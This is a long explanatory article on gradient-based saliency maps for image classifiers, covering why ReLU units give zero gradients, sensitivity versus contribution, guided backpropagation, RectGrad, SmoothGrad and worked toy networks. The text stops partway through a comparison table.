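# Gradient-based saliency maps for image classifiers and the problem of zero gradients in ReLU networks

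## Image classifiers, ReLU units and what a saliency map is asked to show

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "rooster" or "fireboat". A saliency map is a second image, the same size as the photograph, that marks the pixels that mattered to the classifier's output. One common kind, the gradient saliency map, scores each pixel by how strongly the output responds to a small change in that pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed such maps for a large photograph classifier. Engineers use saliency maps to find faults in a classifier. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) also suggests a medical use, in which a map could direct a doctor to the part of a scan that led the classifier to predict a condition. Many of these classifiers contain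 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for any negative input. The gradient through a ReLU is then also zero, so a gradient map can miss pixels that mattered.

### From an array of numbers to a class score

A computer represents an image as an array of numbers. In an ordinary greyscale image, each number runs from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so its array has dimensions height × width × channels (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour image 50 pixels high and 100 pixels wide has 15,000 numbers. Programmers often shift these numbers before passing them to the classifier. Simonyan and colleagues centred their training images on zero, so an input of 0 stood for the average value at that pixel instead of black, and values below the average became negative.

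A convolutional classifier passes the array through a series of layers, and it alternates linear steps with nonlinear ones. In the linear step, unit j multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

z_j = Σ_i w_ji·x_i + b_j

The result z_j is the unit's pre-activation. A nonlinear function f turns it into the unit's activation, x_j = f(z_j). The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training sets the weights and biases, which are then fixed for all images.

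In a convolutional layer, each unit takes a weighted sum over a small patch of its input, and units at different places in the image share one set of weights, called a filter. A filter that responds to a vertical edge therefore responds to it anywhere in the image. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes in all the activations of the layer below. Many networks also have max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. The network of Simonyan and colleagues had five convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 256 in each of the others, followed by fully connected layers. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and its top prediction was wrong for 39.7% of the validation images.

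The network needs the nonlinear step because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear function, in which each pixel has one fixed weight for each class, whatever the image. Those weights would fully describe how the classifier responds to any image, so there would be no need for a separate saliency map for each one.

The last layer produces one number per class, the logit, written S_c for class c. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

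P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the middle logit drops from 1 to 0, the probability of the top class rises to 0.79, although its own logit has not changed. A map of the probability would therefore mix evidence for one class with evidence against its rivals. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues used the logit to generate pictures typical of a class, and they also used it for their saliency maps. Most current work does the same. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the logit as the quantity to explain in problems with several classes, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses the logit of the predicted class. Sundararajan and colleagues, however, define their method for a network whose output lies between 0 and 1, as a probability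 does.

### The ReLU and its derivative

The nonlinear function in question is about as simple as such a function can be:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU unit with a pre-activation of 3 has an activation of 3, and one with a pre-activation of −3 has an activation of 0. A unit is active for a given image if its pre-activation is positive and inactive if it is negative, so the same unit can be active for one image and inactive for another. In a network with random weights, before training, about half of the hidden units (those between the input and the output) are inactive for any one input.

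The derivative of a ReLU unit is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. For example, raising z from 3 to 3.01 raises the output by the same 0.01, while raising z from −3 to −2.99 leaves the output at 0.

The ReLU has no derivative at exactly z = 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Any value from 0 to 1 is a valid "sub-gradient" there, and software has to use one. For convex functions such as the ReLU, PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, uses the sub-gradient smallest in size, which here is 0. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) reported that two other libraries, TensorFlow and JAX, also use 0, and tested whether the choice matters. They drew 1,000 sets of random weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, and computed the training gradients on images of handwritten digits twice, using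 first 0 and then 1 as the derivative at z = 0. In exact arithmetic the two results should practically never differ. In 32-bit arithmetic, the default in these libraries, they differed somewhere in the data for 40% of the weight sets, because rounding turns some tiny pre-activations into exact zeros. The difference disappeared in 64-bit arithmetic.

Bertoin and colleagues studied training and found that the value chosen for ReLU's derivative at exactly zero affected few batches of images, even in 32-bit arithmetic. This choice matters little when reading a saliency map. The zero gradient for negative pre-activations matters more, because it is the function's true slope and no software setting would remove it.

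### From the logit back to the pixels

The gradient of a logit is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each pixel value in the input. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the logit changes when that value changes very slightly and all the others stay fixed. Backpropagation is the usual way to compute the gradient, and it applies the chain rule backwards from the output.

A useful way to picture the result comes from Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A pixel influences the logit along many paths, each of which runs through one unit per layer. Along a single path, the chain rule multiplies all the weights on the way by the local derivatives f′(z) of all the units on the way. The partial derivative is the sum of these products over every path from the pixel to the logit:

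∂S_c/∂x_i = Σ_paths (product of the weights) × (product of the local derivatives)

Take a toy network with a single pixel x, two ReLUs and the logit

S = 3·ReLU(2x − 1) + 4·ReLU(1 − x)

At x = 0.75 the pre-activations are 0.5 and 0.25, so both units are active. The path through the left-hand unit contributes 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 and the path through the right-hand unit contributes −1 × 1 × 4 = −4, so the derivative is 6 − 4 = 2. At x = 2 the pre-activations are 3 and −1, so the right-hand unit is inactive. Its local derivative is 0, so its path contributes 0 and the derivative is 6.

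The local derivative of a ReLU is always 1 or 0, so a path through the network contributes the product of its weights to the gradient if every ReLU on it is active, and nothing otherwise. Max-pooling also blocks paths, because it passes the derivative only to the largest activation in each neighbourhood.

Backpropagation computes the sum over paths without listing them one by one. Even in the small digit network of Bertoin and colleagues, a single pixel has 256 × 256 × 256 paths to a single output, or almost 17 million. Backpropagation starts at the logit with a derivative of 1 and moves down one layer at a time. At each unit, it multiplies each value arriving from the layer above by the connecting weight, adds the results, and multiplies the total by the unit's own local derivative. One forward pass and one backward pass give the derivatives for all pixels, which is much of the method's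 appeal.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Someone looking at a saliency map may want to know how the classifier's output would respond to a slight change in a pixel, or how much that pixel contributed to the classifier's actual output. The first question is about sensitivity, which the gradient measures by definition. People easily confuse the two questions, and the answers can be very different.

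Ancona and colleagues show this with an example that has nothing to do with images. Suppose that a person's total capital in ten years depends on two investments:

C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

The sensitivities of C to x1 and x2 are 1.05 and 10, however much the person has already invested. Her next dollar would therefore return almost ten times as much in x2 as in x1. Now suppose she has put $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2, which gives C = $115,000. Of that sum, x1 contributed 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 and x2 contributed 10 × 1,000 = $10,000. The sensitivities are correct, but someone who used them to explain where the $115,000 came from would wrongly conclude that most of it came from x2.

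The same mistake is easy to make with a photograph. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) discusses an image that a network correctly classifies as "rooster", in which yellow flowers cover part of the bird. A sensitivity map can highlight the flowers, because changing those pixels to reveal more of the rooster would probably raise the "rooster" score. The map correctly shows which pixels would change the score, but the flowers are not evidence of a rooster, so a viewer who reads the map as a list of the evidence will be misled.

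Sensitivity is still useful. Ancona and colleagues point out that it is needed to construct adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an image that make a classifier fail. But they argue that an explanation should usually give the effect of a feature's presence, which is its contribution. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) keeps the two separate. It computes a map of output sensitivity and then a contribution map, which it approximates by multiplying each pixel's sensitivity by its input value.

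Ancona and colleagues also write that the two tasks converge only when the model is linear. Taken literally this sits oddly with their own example, which is linear and reverses the ranking. What they presumably mean is that in a linear model one can get from sensitivity to contribution by simple multiplication, because the rate of 1.05 applies to the first dollar as much as to the hundred-thousandth. In a network with ReLUs the rate changes along the way. The toy network above has a derivative of 6 at x = 2, and 6 × 2 = 12, but its logit has risen only from 4 to 9 since x = 0. So there is no single obvious way to compute contributions in a deep network. Gradient-times-input, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients are rival proposals for doing it, and each gives every pixel an attribution, a signed number that stands for its share in the output. (Usage in the literature is looser, and *Training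 for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* calls the plain gradient an attribution as well.)

A share of the output only makes sense relative to a comparison input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), the paper on DeepLIFT, calls this input the reference; many other papers call it the baseline. It is meant to be neutral, and for photographs Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image. The investment example implicitly used a reference of $0 in both investments. With a reference of $50,000 in x1 and $1,000 in x2, the contributions would have been $52,500 and $0. In both cases, the contributions add up to the output minus the output on the reference: $115,000 − $0 with the zero reference, and $115,000 − $62,500 with the other. This property is called completeness, or summation-to-delta in the DeepLIFT papers. It rules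 out methods that lose part of the output or count some of it twice, but it is a weak test of whether the shares are fair, since a method that credited the whole $115,000 to x1 would also pass.

In a ReLU network, an inactive unit passes back a gradient of zero, so no path through it contributes to the saliency map. But the unit's being inactive for this image, when it would have been active for the reference, may be what explains the output.

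## Computing a saliency map from the gradient

Simonyan and colleagues compute a saliency map from the gradient at the photograph itself, with no reference for comparison. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a class c. This is usually the class with the highest logit, but any class will do, so a photograph of a dog and a cat can have a "dog" map and a "cat" map.
2. Run the photograph forward through the network to get the logit S_c. This also settles which ReLUs are active.
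3. Backpropagate from S_c to the pixels, leaving the weights fixed. The result is one derivative for each number in the image array.
4. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
5. In a colour image, keep only the largest of the three absolute values at each pixel.

The value of the map at row i and column j is therefore

M_ij = max_k |∂S_c/∂x_ijk|

where k runs over the colour channels. If a pixel's derivatives are 0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue, its value in the map is 0.5. For the maps in their paper, Simonyan and colleagues also averaged over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

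Because of the absolute value, the map does not show whether a brighter pixel would raise or lower the logit. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs. It suggests this is because the sign reflects an object's contrast with the background more than its class. For example, the derivatives on a white ball against a dark background would have the opposite sign to those on a dark ball against a white background. In the standard test set of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so a positive derivative does count in favour of the class. Smilkov and colleagues also cap the derivatives at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels usually have derivatives far above the rest, and without a cap the rest of the map can come out almost black.

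### Why the size of a derivative might measure importance

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, in which each pixel value has a fixed weight, and treat the size of the weight as the pixel's importance. A deep network has no such fixed weights. Near a particular image x⁰, however, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates its logit by a linear function:

S_c(x) ≈ S_c(x⁰) + Σ_i w_i·(x_i − x⁰_i), where w_i = ∂S_c/∂x_i at x⁰

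The derivatives w_i take over the role of the weights, and the saliency map is a picture of their sizes.

In a ReLU network the approximation is exact until some ReLU switches on or off, or a max-pooling layer picks a different unit. The toy network from the previous section, S = 3·ReLU(2x − 1) + 4·ReLU(1 − x), has a logit of 2.5 and a derivative of 2 at x = 0.75. For x = 0.8 the approximation gives 2.6, which is correct. For x = 2 it gives 5, but the true logit is 9, because the right-hand unit switches off at x = 1.

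Simonyan and colleagues also describe the map as showing which pixels need the least change to affect the score the most, and they expect these pixels to lie on the object. The Taylor expansion supports only the first claim, which is what sensitivity means. Experiments are needed to test whether the sensitive pixels lie on the object, and in the rooster image they may lie on the flowers in front of it instead.

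### The logit and the probability

Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit because the softmax probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. When they generated pictures typical of a class from the probability instead, the results were less striking. They report no such comparison for saliency maps, but the derivative of the probability shows the same dependence:

∂P_c/∂x_i = P_c·(∂S_c/∂x_i − Σ_k P_k·∂S_k/∂x_i)

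In the earlier example, the logits were 2, 1 and 0. A pixel that lowers the middle logit at a rate of 1 and leaves the other two unchanged has a derivative of 0 in a map of the top logit, but 0.67 × 0.24, or about 0.16, in a map of the top probability. Another drawback of using the probability is that the whole map fades when the classifier is most confident, because the two terms in the brackets cancel as P_c approaches 1.

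In an earlier paper, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed explaining a single prediction by the gradient of the class probability at that data point. They wanted a method that worked for any classifier, including those that output only a label. For those, they fitted a smooth approximation that estimates the class probability from the labels of nearby points, and took its gradient.

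Baehrens and colleagues tested their method on measurements of 150 iris flowers, using a classifier that separated *Iris versicolor* from two other species. According to the gradients, *Iris setosa* differed from *versicolor* in having smaller petals, and *Iris virginica* in having larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole data set would have missed this difference. They also noted that their explanation is zero wherever the probability is flat, so the problem of zero gradients predates its ReLU version.

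### Using the map to find objects

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the sensitive pixels lie on the object by entering the localisation part of ILSVRC-2013, an annual image recognition contest. Programs in this part had to draw a box around the object. The researchers had trained their network only on class labels, without any boxes.

A saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a face, so "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" uses the map as a starting point for segmenting the image by colour. Pixels above the map's 95th percentile serve as examples of the object's colours, and those below the 30th percentile as examples of the background's. An existing algorithm, GraphCut, then divides the whole image into object and background. The paper draws a bounding box around the largest connected piece of the object, and repeats the procedure for each of the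 five classes with the highest logits.

The method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, the share of test images for which none of its five guesses was right. The contest winner, which did train on boxes, had an error of 29.9%. The group's entry from the year before, which used older techniques and also trained on boxes, had an error of 50.0% on the same data.

So the maps do carry information about where objects are, but the 46.4% error is hard to interpret as a score for the maps alone. A correct guess needed the right class as well as the right box, and the network left the right class out of its top five for 17.7% of the validation images. About 18 of the 46 points therefore probably come from wrong classes. On the other hand, much of the object's outline came from the colour segmentation. Simonyan and colleagues also did not report the error for a fixed box in the middle of every image, which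 would have been a useful comparison because people tend to photograph objects in the centre.

### Three backward rules at a ReLU

At about the same time, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a different backward pass, the deconvolutional network, to see what pattern in an image had activated a particular unit. Their method sets all other activations in that unit's layer to zero and works back to the pixels by reversing each layer in turn. It undoes max-pooling by putting each value back where the maximum had been, applies a ReLU, and then applies the layer's flipped filters. They included the ReLU to keep the reconstructed activations non-negative, as they are in the classifier.

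Zeiler and Fergus used the pictures to find faults in the early layers of a leading classifier. They improved its accuracy by making its first-layer filters smaller and more closely spaced.

Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that the deconvolutional network performs almost the same computation as backpropagation. The two treat filters and max-pooling the same way and differ only at the ReLU. Backpropagation blocks the signal if the unit's pre-activation was negative in the forward pass, while the deconvolutional network blocks it if the signal itself is negative in the backward pass.

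In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined the two conditions in a method they called guided backpropagation. Their classifier had no max-pooling, and the deconvolutional network did not produce sharp images of its higher layers. Their rule also blocks negative signals, because these come from units that lower the activation they wanted to visualize.

In the table, z is the unit's pre-activation, R is the signal arriving from the layer above, and the last four columns give the value each rule passes down.

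| Backward rule | Passes R on if | z = 3, R = 2 | z = 3, R = −2 | z = −3, R = 2 | z = −3, R = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | z > 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | R > 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation still blocks the signal at every inactive unit, so it does not solve the problem of zero gradients. Its output is also not a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge for both modified rules, so the Taylor argument no longer applies to either one. However, guided backpropagation produces a much cleaner picture, with crisp outlines where the plain gradient gives scattered dots.

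### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

The crisp outlines have little to do with the classifier's decision. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved this in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* for a network that has one convolutional layer with ReLUs, followed by a fully connected layer that produces the logits. The network's weights are random, so it has learned no decision that the outlines could explain.

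Consider one small patch y of the image. Each filter w_i responds to it with a pre-activation of w_i·y, and a weight V_i connects the resulting unit to the chosen logit. The patch's part of the map is a sum over the filters that are active on it:

Gradient: Σ_i V_i·w_i

Guided backpropagation: Σ_i max(0, V_i)·w_i

A filter is active if w_i·y is positive, meaning it resembles the patch y at least slightly. The average of many random filters that all slightly resemble y is a scaled copy of y. In the gradient, the random weights V_i are negative as often as positive, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, so the copies add up. The combined patches approximately reproduce the input image, whichever logit the calculation started from.

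The proof needs a large but realistic number of filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand 3 × 3 pixel colour filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. Small filters greatly reduce the number needed. In a random network whose units each took the whole image as input, 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 filters did in the convolutional network. The deconvolutional rule gives only noise in the simple network, because it also includes the inactive filters, and the average of all random filters is zero. With max-pooling, which mostly selects active units, the deconvolutional rule also begins to reproduce the image.

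For trained networks, Nie and colleagues give an approximate argument and experiments instead of a proof. Trained filters respond only to certain patterns, such as edges, so guided backpropagation recovers only the parts of the image that contain those patterns. In VGG-16, a standard photograph classifier, Nie and colleagues found that the signals from different units in the first fully connected layer were nearly the same when they reached the pixels, so the choice of class hardly affected the map.

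They checked this by computing maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images. The two maps differed far more with the plain gradient than with either modified rule. They also changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, while the maps from the two modified rules stayed almost the same.

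These experiments are good evidence against the modified rules, because a map that is the same for every class cannot explain why the network chose a particular class. They are weaker evidence for the plain gradient, because its maps also differed strongly between classes in a VGG-16 with random weights, where they were pure noise. A large difference between classes therefore does not show that a map is informative.

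Later work supports the criticism. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) attributes the failure of many modified backpropagation rules to signals from different classes converging to nearly the same direction. Unmodified backpropagation does not have this problem. Tests that randomise a trained network's weights also count against guided backpropagation.

### RectGrad and irrelevant features

The plain gradient depends on the class, but its maps are noisy. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, attribute the noise to features that are irrelevant to the decision but still activate ReLUs, so the gradient flows back to them. They trained a classifier on small photographs after replacing the upper left corner of each with random dots. The corner could not help with the task, and accuracy hardly changed, but the saliency maps were still nonzero there.

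Kim and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be "untruthful", which seems too strong. Training doesn't force a network's response to useless pixels to be exactly zero, and if the logit does change slightly with the dots, a sensitivity map should show it. The experiment does show that a pixel can be bright in the map without helping the classifier.

Their remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, is a stricter backward rule. It multiplies each unit's activation a by the signal R arriving from above, and passes R on only if the product exceeds a threshold τ:

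pass R on if a·R > τ

With a threshold of 1, a unit with a signal of 2 passes the signal on if its activation is 3, since the product is 6, but not if its activation is 0.1, since the product is 0.2. At the pixels, the method multiplies the signal by the pixel value and keeps only positive results. With τ = 0, the method is the same as guided backpropagation followed by this last step.

Kim and colleagues set τ separately for each layer, as a percentile of the products in that layer. Between the 20th and 80th percentiles the maps barely changed, because most activations are zero and τ stayed close to zero. In this range the maps resembled those from guided backpropagation and largely reproduced the image. Above the 80th percentile they became sparser, and above the 95th a map for a butterfly showed little more than the spots on its wings. Kim and colleagues used the 98th percentile for most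 comparisons.

They argue that RectGrad escapes the result of Nie and colleagues because the assumptions of the proof do not hold for it. But the result could still be true of RectGrad for other reasons. Their better evidence is that RectGrad maps changed when they altered images to fool the classifier, although they judged this by eye. Because a strict threshold makes any map look cleaner, they removed all but the top 5% of values from the competing maps, and still found RectGrad's maps more focused on the object.

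### Shattered gradients

The noise could also come from the shape of the function a ReLU network computes. The gradient is constant as long as the same ReLUs stay active, and it jumps when a ReLU switches on or off. In the toy network, the derivative is −4 for x below 0.5, 2 between 0.5 and 1, and 6 above 1. A deep network has a vast number of such regions, so the gradient may jump many times between two images that look identical.

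Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how depth affects these jumps. They built networks with a single number as input, 200 ReLUs per layer and random weights, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and the derivatives at neighbouring inputs were almost uncorrelated.

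They also proved how fast the similarity disappears, assuming that half of the ReLUs in each layer are active for any given input and a quarter are active for both of any two inputs. Of all the paths through L layers, a fraction (1/2)^L is open for one input and a fraction (1/4)^L is open for both. So only (1/2)^L of the paths open for one input are also open for the other. The correlation between the two gradients falls at the same rate, to about 0.001 after ten layers. In residual networks, which have skip connections that add a layer's input to its output, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L, if the network also rescales its activations.

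This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that saliency maps are noisy for the same reason. Balduzzi and colleagues, who were studying why deep networks are hard to train, analyzed networks before training and expect the shattering to decrease as training proceeds. The assumption about active units also fits two unrelated images better than two near-copies of one photograph, which would share most of their active units.

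Smilkov and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a trained photograph classifier. They gradually added noise to a photograph, always too little for a person to notice, and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The derivatives fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative in the image, although the classifier gave the correct answer throughout. This was a single example, but it shows that a pixel's brightness in a saliency map can depend on differences nobody can see.

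### Averaging over noisy copies

If the fluctuations are meaningless, averaging should remove them. SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes the gradient for every copy and takes the mean:

SmoothGrad_c(x) = (1/n)·Σ_j ∂S_c/∂x at x + ε_j

Each ε_j is a noise image whose values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The derivatives must be averaged before their signs are removed, because derivatives of 2 and −2 average to 0, but their absolute values average to 2.

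In the toy network, the derivative jumps from 2 to 6 at x = 1, but averaging it over noisy copies of the input makes the rise gradual. With σ = 0.1 and many copies, about 31% of the copies of x = 0.95 land above 1, so the average derivative is 0.69 × 2 + 0.31 × 6, or about 3.2. At x = 1.05 the proportions are reversed and the average is about 4.8.

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually worked best, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) still used 10% noise and 50 copies. Its maps show how strongly each part of a training image influenced a later prediction, rather than explaining a logit, but the smoothing is the same. Smoothing with 50 copies takes 50 forward and backward passes instead of one.

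The evidence that SmoothGrad improves the maps is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues looked through 200 images and judged its maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient, especially for objects on a uniform background. They had no correct maps to compare with. They call their explanation of the noise a conjecture and write that the method might work for other reasons, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. The averaged map also describes the classifier's behaviour around the image instead of at it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, accepts this small loss of precision in exchange for a much clearer map.

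Noise can reveal the effect of an inactive ReLU only if it is strong enough to activate the unit. If the unit's pre-activation is so far below zero that it stays inactive in all 50 noisy copies, the paths through it contribute nothing to the average gradient.

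## Why an inactive ReLU blocks the gradient yet affects the output

The problem of zero gradients appears even in networks with two inputs and a single hidden ReLU. The inputs switch the ReLU off, which lowers the output in Network A and raises it in Network B, yet every derivative is zero in both networks.

### Network A: a drop in the output with no gradient

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, gave an example whose numbers the following network reproduces:

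o = 0.1 + 0.2·ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 + 2)

The reference is 0 for both inputs. There the pre-activation is 2, the unit outputs 2, and o = 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5. Now set both inputs to −1, a possible pixel value if the images are centred on zero. The pre-activation is −1 − 2 + 2 = −1, the unit outputs 0, and o = 0.1. Nothing else has changed, so the two inputs caused the drop of 0.4. The chain rule nevertheless gives

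∂o/∂x1 = 0.2 × 0 × 1 = 0

∂o/∂x2 = 0.2 × 0 × 2 = 0

As both inputs decrease together from 0 to −1, the pre-activation is 2 − 3t when each input equals −t. The output falls steadily until t = 2/3, where the unit switches off, and then stays at 0.1. The gradient at (−1, −1) measures only this flat stretch.

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, would almost certainly also return zero here with 50 copies. Noise with σ = 0.1 on each input gives the pre-activation a standard deviation of about 0.22, but the pre-activation must rise by more than 1 to activate the unit, which would happen in only about four copies in a million. DeepLIFT, which compares the unit's activation of 0 with its activation of 2 on the reference, assigns a third of the drop to x1 and two thirds to x2.

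### Network B: either input is enough

In their 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues used a network in which the output rises:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i1 − i2)

At the reference input (0, 0), the pre-activation is 1 and y = 0. At (1, 1), the pre-activation is −1 and y = 1. The unit has a negative weight to the output, so switching it off raises y. When i1 + i2 is between 0 and 1, y equals that sum. Above 1, y stays at 1 and its derivatives with respect to both inputs are zero. The output is then saturated, so a small change in either input no longer affects it, even though the inputs raised y from 0 to 1.

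The gradient is therefore zero when the evidence is strongest. At (0.4, 0.4), the output is 0.8 and both derivatives are 1, but at (0.6, 0.6), the output has reached its maximum of 1 and both derivatives are 0. Sundararajan and colleagues also measured saturation in a classifier trained on photographs.

Occlusion, an alternative that needs no gradients, replaces part of the image and measures how much the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus did this with segments of photographs. Occlusion also fails on Network B. Setting i1 to 0 raises the pre-activation from −1 to 0, so the unit still outputs 0 and y is still 1. The same happens with i2. Only setting both to 0 brings y down to 0, because either input alone is enough to keep y at 1. The tests correctly show that the output does not need one input when the other is present, but someone who read the results as contributions would wrongly conclude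 that neither input had any part in the output.

Occluding two pixels at a time would work for Network B, but it takes a lot of computation, because an image of 50 × 100 pixels has about 12.5 million pairs and each needs its own forward pass. It would also miss three pixels that can each stand in for the others. Covering larger patches helps when the redundant pixels are neighbours, but not when they are far apart, such as on the two wheels of a bicycle.

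Occlusion does somewhat better on Network A. Resetting x2 to 0 raises the output from 0.1 to 0.3, so half of the drop is attributed to x2. Resetting x1 brings the pre-activation exactly to 0 and leaves the output at 0.1, so x1 still seems irrelevant.

### What an output of zero means

*Not Just A Black Box* explains its example by noting that a ReLU that does not fire "can still carry information". An output of 0 shows that the pre-activation was not positive, but not how far below zero it was, because −0.01 and −100 both produce 0. In Network A, a zero from the hidden unit means that x1 + 2·x2 is −2 or less.

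How much this matters for the output depends on what the unit would otherwise have passed on. Suppose its activation is a on the image and a⁰ on the reference, and a weight w connects it to a unit in the next layer. Its effect on that unit's pre-activation, relative to the reference, is

w·(a − a⁰)

An inactive unit has a = 0, so its effect is −w·a⁰. In Network A this is −0.2 × 2 = −0.4, which is the whole drop. In Network B it is −(−1) × 1 = 1, which is the whole rise. If the unit is also inactive on the reference, its effect is zero.

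The problem therefore depends on the biases. When the reference is all zeros, a first-layer unit's pre-activation on it equals the unit's bias, so the unit can have switched off relative to the reference only if its bias is positive. The hidden units have a bias of 2 in Network A and 1 in Network B. Shrikumar and colleagues note that in a network without biases, every activation is zero on an all-zero reference. No unit can then have switched off relative to that reference, although units could still switch off relative to another one.

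### Inactive units and dead units

Networks A and B each have a unit that is active on the reference and inactive on the image. For such a unit, it is wrong to read a zero gradient as a zero contribution.

A unit that is inactive on both the reference and the input has an activation of 0 on both, so it contributes nothing to the difference in output. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models, works through such a case and calls it a failure. The unit is ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2), with a reference of (−1, −1) and an input of (0, 0). The pre-activation rises from −4 to −2, so the unit is inactive along the whole line between the two points. The gradient is zero, and so is the result of integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along that line. The paper argues that the inputs do matter, because at (2.1, 0) the output would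 be 0.1.

If the unit outputs 0 on both the reference and the actual input, there is no difference to divide among its inputs, so zero seems the right contribution for each. How the unit would respond to some third input doesn't change this. Zero is less clearly right when the unit's inputs have opposing effects, because one may be the only thing stopping another from activating the unit. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule addresses such cancellation.

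A dead unit is inactive on every image. For example, a ReLU with weights 1 and 2, a bias of −10 and inputs between −1 and 1 has a pre-activation of at most −7, so it always outputs zero. Deleting it would not change the network's output, so zero is the correct value for both the unit's contribution to that output and the output's sensitivity to the inputs through the unit.

Some papers use "dead" more loosely. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) calls any ReLU with a zero gradient a "dead neuron". By that definition, about half the hidden units of an untrained network would be dead for any given image, although many of them would be active for other images.

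The gradient at the image is zero in all these cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Running the reference through the network shows which of the inactive units are active on the reference, but finding dead units requires running the whole data set through it. Under the assumption that Balduzzi and colleagues made about active units, a quarter of all units would be active on the reference but inactive on the image, and another quarter would be inactive on both. The zero gradient would therefore be misleading for about half of the inactive units, at least in an untrained network and for an image unrelated to the reference.

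### Why the map rarely looks wrong

On Network A the saliency map is completely black, which would make any viewer suspicious. In a deep network, a pixel usually has other paths to the logit, and these keep the map from going blank. Adding one more ReLU to Network A is enough to show the effect:

o = 0.1 + 0.2·ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 + 2) + 0.1·ReLU(−x1)

At (−1, −1) the new unit has a pre-activation of 1, so it is active and adds 0.1 to the output, which is now 0.2. At the reference input the new unit outputs 0 and the output o is still 0.5. The inputs therefore lower the output by 0.3. The gradient at (−1, −1) is (−0.1, 0).

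The map now shows x1 as the only pixel that matters. Scaled to its largest value, it would show x1 as white and x2 as black. Yet resetting x2 to 0 changes the output from 0.2 to 0.4, while resetting x1 changes it less, from 0.2 to 0.1. The sign is also misleading because it reflects only the remaining path, through which x1 raised the output, even though the inputs together lowered it.

Real networks have far more paths. In the digit network from the first section, which has three hidden layers, about an eighth of a pixel's paths to an output, or 2.1 million, stay open if half the units in each layer are active. The map will therefore almost never be blank, even though the other seven eighths of the paths add nothing to it. Many of the blocked paths may not matter for the output, but we can't tell from the map. Experiments are needed to find out how much the blocked paths distort real maps.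 On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues inferred that saturation was uncommon.

### The deconvolutional and guided rules

The table compares the plain gradient with the two modified backward rules for both inputs of each network. The last row shows occlusion, which is the original output minus the output after setting that input alone to 0.

| Method | Network A at (−1, −1) | Network A with the added ReLU at (−1, −1) | Network B at (1, 1) | Network B at (0.3, 0.3) |
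|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Deconvolutional network | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.4) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
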